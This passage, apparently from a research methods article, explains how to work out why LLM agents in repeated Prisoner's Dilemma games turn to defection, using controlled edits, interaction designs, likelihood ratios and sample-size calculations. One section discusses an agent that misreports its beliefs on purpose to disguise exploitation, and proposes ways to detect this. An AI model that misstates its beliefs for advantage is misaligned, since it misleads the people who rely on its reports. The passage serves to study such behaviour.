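| Always defects | 91 | 96 | 34 | 94 |
| Random | 0 | 26 | 32 | 87 |
| Grim trigger | 10 | 21 | 41 | 88 |
| Tit-for-tat | 49 | 51 | 71 | 35 |

The rows for the random and grim-trigger opponents show again that a model can choose the right move in the Prisoner's Dilemma without a correct belief about its opponent. The model rarely identified either opponent, but it usually defected, which happened to be the right move against a random player and against a grim trigger it had already provoked.

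Games against tit-for-tat are revealing because the best move is to cooperate. The model's average confidence that it faced tit-for-tat fell from 56 percent in the first ten rounds to 43 percent in the last ten, while its probability of defecting rose from 55 to 73 percent. These averages combine games in which the model recognized tit-for-tat and cooperated with games in which it decided that the opponent always defects, and defected. Its moves mostly fitted its beliefs, so the problem was in how it formed those beliefs from the record.

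The ten-round window contributed to the mistake. Once both players have defected for ten rounds, tit-for-tat and a player that always defects produce the same visible record, so a model had no grounds in that record to be nearly certain that its opponent always defects. With these payoffs and a 70 percent chance of continuing, permanent defection earns 3.3 points on average. Trying cooperation once earns an average of 7 points if the opponent plays tit-for-tat and 2.3 if it always defects. The attempt is therefore worth making if the chance of tit-for-tat is above 21 percent.

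In 94.6 percent of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended with a wrong identification, the model had held the correct one earlier in the same reasoning and then abandoned it. The model also expressed confusion less often as the game went on, whether or not its belief was right, so an agent that sounds confident late in a run may just have stopped checking.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues report that changes in belief tended to come before changes in the intended move. This is weak evidence that the belief caused the move, because the prompt told the model to think about what the opponent was likely to do before considering which action would serve it best. The model may only have been following instructions. They also tested removing single sentences, and in one round they describe in detail, removing a sentence about the opponent's steady cooperation changed the text the model predicted afterwards.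 But they didn't try to reverse a mistaken belief once it had settled, which would show whether the defection depended on it.

They also looked for ideas that the model had not written down, using a method that estimates which later words each layer's activations make more likely. In one game against tit-for-tat, words related to exploitation appeared in this readout 605 tokens before the model first mentioned them. Across all games, in about 71 percent of the rounds where the readout contained words about punishment, the written reasoning did not. The readout shows which ideas were available to the model, but testing whether fear of punishment influenced its moves again requires an intervention.

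### Beliefs that the agent may misreport

A stated belief can be wrong because the agent has lost track, or because it has a reason to give a false answer. An agent that plans to exploit its partner might claim to expect the partner to defect, so that its own defection looks like self-defence. The record, the stated belief and the move would then look the same as if the agent had misread the record and responded sensibly to its mistaken belief.

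If an internal probe reads 0.9 and the agent says 0.2, the agent may be lying, but the probe can't confirm it. Sobotka and colleagues found that stated beliefs are often less accurate than internal ones even when the model has no apparent reason to lie. The gap suggests lying only if it is larger than it was early in the run, or larger than it is for questions where the agent would gain nothing from a false answer.

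Varying who will read the answer is a better test. The researcher tells one copy of the agent that its estimate is private, another that the partner will see it, and a third that it will earn points for accuracy. Unlike an agent that has misread the record, one that misreports for advantage has a reason to change its answer. If all three copies say 0.2, the answer is probably sincere, although an agent that distrusts the promise of privacy would also give the same answer to all three.

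## Combining the tests on one case

We can now apply several tests together to the agent that cooperates for 120 rounds and then mostly defects. All figures for this agent are invented.

Suppose the players know that each round has a 99 percent chance of being followed by another, so an approaching end can't explain the change. The partner cooperated until it defected in rounds 118 and 120. From round 121 to round 148, the agent defected 22 times and cooperated 6 times. The partner cooperated in the round after 5 of the agent's 6 cooperations, but after only 3 of its 22 defections. The agent could probably have restored cooperation, yet in replays from round 150 it cooperates only 20 percent of the time.

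That leaves four main explanations. The agent may know what its partner did and be retaliating. It may be copying recent defections in its transcript. It may falsely believe that the partner will defect no matter what the agent does. Or the transcript may be too long for the agent, regardless of its content. In the table, an asterisk marks a result that at least one other explanation also predicts.

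| Test at round 150 | Retaliation | Copying | False belief | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh agent without history | Cooperates* | Cooperates* | Cooperates* | Cooperates* |
| Short accurate record | Defects | Cooperates* | Cooperates* | Cooperates* |
| Friendly history of the same length | Cooperates* | Cooperates* | Cooperates* | Defects |
| Correct tally of the partner's reactions | Defects* | Defects* | Cooperates | Defects* |
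| Bonus of 6 points for cooperating | Cooperates* | Defects | Cooperates* | No clear prediction |
| Question about the partner's reactions | Accurate* | Accurate* | Too pessimistic | No clear prediction |

As the first row shows, a fresh agent again doesn't help. In a more extreme case from *Layered Mutability* (2026), restoring an agent's original instructions and clearing its memory gave it exactly the same input as the control condition, so the two conditions were bound to match.

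The short record, the friendly history and the tally would be enough to identify the explanation if only one were true. Several may be true at once, in which case the researcher has to vary the suspected causes in combination.

### Crossing length with content

In an ordinary run, the history gets longer as defections accumulate, so the effects of length and content are hard to separate. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) had a similar problem with logical proofs. Deeper proofs came with longer contexts (correlation 0.97), and in a regression, context length accounted for nearly all the models' failures. When proofs of different depths shared the same context, depth and context length both mattered, with coefficients of −0.36 and −0.54 respectively.

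For the agent at round 150, the researcher writes four versions of the history. The long versions are full transcripts, and the short ones state the same facts in a few sentences. The hostile versions report what really happened. In the friendly versions, both players cooperated throughout, and the scores match. The table shows how often the agent cooperates.

| | Friendly | Hostile |
|---|---|---|
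| Short | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Long | 0.88 | 0.20 |

Length alone lowers cooperation by 0.04, and hostile content alone lowers it by 0.42. If the two effects simply added up, the agent would cooperate at a rate of 0.92 − 0.04 − 0.42 = 0.46 with the long hostile history. It actually cooperates at 0.20. The further loss of 0.26 is the *interaction*, the amount by which hostile content does more damage in a long history than in a short one:

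(0.88 − 0.20) − (0.92 − 0.50) = 0.26

Copying could produce this interaction, because only the long hostile version has many lines of defection to copy. A false belief could also produce it, because the partner's reactions are harder to work out from 149 rounds than from a short summary.

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) used a two-by-two design with real agents in AppWorld. They froze each task just after the agent had changed a database. They then varied whether the history reported that the change had succeeded or failed, and whether the database contained the change. Two models continued from 65 such points, for 1,040 continuations in all. The table gives the percentage of tasks they completed.

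| | Database unchanged | Database changed |
|---|---|---|
| History reports failure | 45.4 | 38.5 |
| History reports success | 28.5 | 48.8 |

A report of success lowered completion by 17 points when it was false and raised it by 10 when it was true. Averaged over both databases, it lowered completion by only about 3 points, so a researcher who looked only at the average might conclude that the report hardly mattered. The success and failure reports also differed in detail, and only the failure report stated that no data had changed, which may account for part of the interaction.

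### Why no percentage is due to strategy

No single percentage of the agent's decline can be attributed to strategy, because the same data give different percentages depending on whether the researcher changes the content or the length first, and neither order is more correct. The total fall is 0.92 − 0.20 = 0.72. If the researcher changes the content first, content accounts for 0.42 of this, or 58 percent, and length for the other 42 percent. If the researcher changes the length first, content accounts for 0.68, or 94 percent, and length for 6 percent.

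The biologist Richard Lewontin illustrated this problem in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006; first published in 1974). If two men build a wall by each laying bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one man only makes the mortar while the other does all the bricklaying, the amounts of mortar and brick in the wall don't tell us how much each man contributed. The 0.26 in our example is like the second wall, since it requires a history that is both long and hostile.

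Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, is less pessimistic. He defines a cause's strength as the difference between the outcome with the cause and the outcome with a stated alternative, under fixed background conditions. By this definition, the strength of hostile content relative to friendly content is 0.42 when the history is short and 0.68 when it is long. Both figures are meaningful, but each applies only to its own history length.

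If we ignore this, the percentages can total more than 100. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* cites estimates of the share of esophageal cancer deaths attributable to each of five risk factors, such as smoking and alcohol. The five shares add up to 115.8 percent. Our figures add up to 136 percent if we credit each cause with everything that removing it would restore, which is 94 percent for content and 42 percent for length.

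The Shapley values used earlier would avoid this by averaging over the two orders, which gives content 76 percent and length 24 percent. But averaging splits the interaction equally between the two, which is a convention rather than a finding about the agent. The percentages also depend on the scale. The interaction is 36 percent of the decline when measured in probabilities and 24 percent in log-odds.

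Even an agreed percentage for content wouldn't be a percentage for strategy, because copying and false beliefs also depend on what the history contains.

### Dividing the effect of content

A payoff change and a belief question can help distinguish strategy from degradation. For the belief question, the researcher asks copies of the agent how likely the partner is to cooperate next round if the agent cooperates now. Given the long hostile history, the copies answer 40 percent, although the partner has recently responded to cooperation with cooperation 5 times out of 6. When the researcher adds a correct tally of the partner's reactions, the answer rises to 80 percent.

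The researcher then samples moves with the tally alone and with the tally plus a 6-point bonus for cooperating. Versions without the bonus include an equally prominent notice that the payoffs haven't changed.

| Added to the long history | Cooperation, friendly | Cooperation, hostile | Effect of hostile content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of unchanged payoffs | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| The same notice and a correct tally | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
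| Bonus and a correct tally | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.18 |

The tally removes 0.14 of the content effect and also corrects the agent's stated belief, so that part of the effect probably came from a false belief. The bonus removes another 0.36, which fits retaliation, because the agent largely stops punishing its partner when it has more to lose by doing so. Neither change removes the remaining 0.18, so copying is the best candidate for that part. Rewording the repeated lines of the transcript would test this directly.

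These amounts, like the percentages, depend on the order of the steps. If the researcher had added the bonus before the tally, the bonus might have removed more than 0.36, because an agent that expects its partner to defect also has a reason to accept the bonus. The estimate for copying may be too low, because a large, prominent bonus could overcome a weak tendency to copy, and the researcher would then count that tendency as retaliation.

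### Updating the odds

A researcher who wants an overall judgment can assign odds to the explanations, such as retaliation and copying. The "main" cause here is the one whose removal would restore more cooperation in the long hostile history. If the two are equally likely to be the main cause before testing, the odds start at 1 to 1. The researcher then multiplies the odds by each result's likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that result if retaliation is the main cause divided by its probability if copying is.

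| Result | Likelihood ratio | Odds for retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh agent cooperates | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Cooperation is only 0.50 with the short hostile record | 5 | 5 to 1 |
| The bonus greatly raises cooperation | 4 | 20 to 1 |

Odds of 20 to 1 are a probability of about 95 percent. The ratios are guesses, so the researcher should state them and try others. The starting odds matter too. *Feedback That Backfires* found that when small models repeated a failed call, the call's wording had a larger effect than its meaning at every model size tested. For a small model, a researcher might therefore start at 3 to 1 in favor of copying. The same results would then give odds of about 7 to 1 for retaliation, or 87 percent.

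Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the tests are independent once we know which explanation is true, but tests from one checkpoint usually aren't. For example, the partner might have sent an unusually insulting message in round 149 that appears in both the short record and the transcript. That one message could make the agent defect with the short record and also make it less inclined to keep to its usual pattern, so that it responds to the bonus.

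The same problem arises in medicine. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that the accuracy of a second test can depend on the result of the first. The researcher can correct for this by using a ratio for the bonus that takes the short-record result into account. If the ratio drops from 4 to 1.5, the final odds are 7.5 to 1, or 88 percent. If the bonus adds nothing new, the odds stay at 5 to 1, or 83 percent. The researcher could estimate this ratio by running both tests on agents built to retaliate or to copy, and could reduce the dependence by repeating the tests in other runs.

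### Order and sample size

It makes sense to start with the tests that need the fewest model calls and to skip any for which the remaining explanations predict the same result. The table shows the approximate number of calls for each test in this case, assuming one call per move.

| Test | Model calls |
|---|---|
| Statistics on the log, and a check for software changes | 0 |
| Unedited replays of round 150 | 50 |
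| Factual and belief questions | 40 |
| Two-by-two design, 70 samples per version | 280 |
| Tally and bonus, 160 samples per version | 960 |
| Continuations of 30 rounds with a live partner, 32 in each of two conditions | 3,840 |
| New games of 150 rounds, 32 in each of two conditions | 19,200 |

The unedited replays come early because every later comparison depends on them. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) reran each checkpoint of a social-deduction game with and without edits, using the unedited runs to measure how much the model's answers varied when nothing had been changed.

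The number of samples depends on the difference the researcher wants to detect. *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* gives a standard formula for comparing two proportions, p₁ and p₂, whose average is p̄:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1−p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂))]² / (p₁−p₂)²

Here n is the number of independent observations in each condition. The 1.96 sets a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, and the 0.84 sets an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. For cooperation rates of 0.9 and 0.6, n is 31.5, so the researcher needs 32 runs per condition. Distinguishing 0.9 from 0.75 takes about 100 runs per condition.

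Detecting an interaction takes more data than detecting a simple difference of the same size, because an interaction combines the random error of four rates. Detecting the 0.26 interaction with the same power takes about 70 samples per version of the history. Detecting the tally's effect on the hostile history, a rise from 0.20 to 0.34, takes about 160.

Before looking at any results, the researcher should write down the table of predictions, the likelihood ratios, the sample sizes and the smallest effect that would count. Otherwise, they can too easily find a reason why any result fits the favored explanation. Six independent tests at the 5 percent level also have a 26 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm.

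A prediction made in advance can also count against an appealing explanation if it fails. In another experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues, agents had entered a wrong value in a grid. If agents simply copy their earlier actions, they should do better when the history is edited to show that they entered the correct value. Instead, they got 44 percent of the remaining targets right, compared with 50 percent with the unedited history. A note that gave the correct value and admitted the error raised the score to 66 percent, compared with 51 percent for a neutral note.

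*Form, Not Content?* (2026) set two requirements in advance for methods of getting small models to repair their own code. A method had to beat no intervention, then beat a placebo of the same form with the useful content removed. The bonus in our example should meet the same standard, with the notice that payoffs are unchanged as its placebo.

### Counting runs, not rounds

If the researcher only wants to know how the agent responds to one game's history up to round 150, the 32 observations per condition can be 32 calls that all start from that history. To support a claim about how the agent behaves late in games generally, the researcher needs observations from 32 separate games.

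The rounds of one game can't substitute for separate games, because one defection makes the next more likely. If every pair of the last 30 rounds has a correlation of 0.5, those rounds contain about as much information as 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.5) = 1.9 independent rounds. Treating them as 30 independent rounds doesn't change the estimated cooperation rate, but it makes the estimate look about four times as precise as it is.

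Agents that interact aren't independent of one another either. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, put eight copies of a model in each run and had them discuss a budget for 30 rounds. The copies' answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire changed more than those of copies that had received the same briefing but hadn't talked. Because copies in the same run had influenced one another, Zheng and colleagues reduced each run to one average and compared those averages.

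They used an exact permutation test, which counts how many ways of dividing the runs into two groups would give a difference at least as large as the observed one. With three runs in each group there are 20 ways, and swapping the groups gives an equally large difference, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/20, or 0.10. With four in each group the minimum is 2/70, or 0.03. Liu and colleagues ran each combination of settings in "The Memory Curse" three times, so this test couldn't find a significant difference between two recall lengths for a single model and game, however many rounds each run lasted.

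The results also show how much runs can differ. With 40 rounds of recall, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in 34.2 percent of Traveler's Dilemma choices, with a standard deviation of 46.6 points between runs. That is roughly what we would see if one of the three runs cooperated almost throughout and the other two hardly at all, in which case the average wouldn't describe any of them.

Counting repeated observations as independent is a common mistake. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, found it in 46 percent of a sample of animal studies. Language-model research can also have far more observations than independent units. One set of measurements in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) had 5,200 responses but only 8 distinct prompts, so the paper averages within each prompt before comparing prompts.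 For simulations, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends at least 10 independent runs and describes 30 as comfortable.

### When tests conflict or the run is lost

Suppose the bonus restores cooperation, which suggests the agent was retaliating, but rewording the repeated lines also restores it, which suggests the agent was copying. The agent may be doing both, and either change may be enough to restore cooperation. Or one of the tests may have failed, because the reworded history left out a betrayal or the agent treated the bonus as an order to cooperate. The researcher should check these possibilities with a differently worded history and a notice that favors defection.

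If the conflict remains, the report should give the cooperation rate and number of samples for every version, and name the explanations that are still possible. Averaging the tests into one score would hide the disagreement. The report should also distinguish an effect that the data rule out from one that they leave unresolved. For one of their controls, Pakhomov and colleagues decided in advance that an effect had to exceed 3 percentage points. They estimated it at 4.6 points but reported it as unresolved because the interval began at 2.989.

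Without a checkpoint, the single-move tests will still work in the Prisoner's Dilemma if the exact text and the model are available, even if the game software is gone. If only the log of moves remains, the researcher can date the change and look at the agent's reactions, but can't separate retaliation from copying when both fit the moves.

If the model is still available, new games with the same settings can provide indirect evidence about the original run. Suppose 20 of 32 new games collapse, and the tests indicate retaliation in 17 of those 20. Retaliation is then a reasonable first guess for the original run, provided its log resembles theirs. The researcher should report this as a finding about the new games and say that nobody tested the cause in the original.
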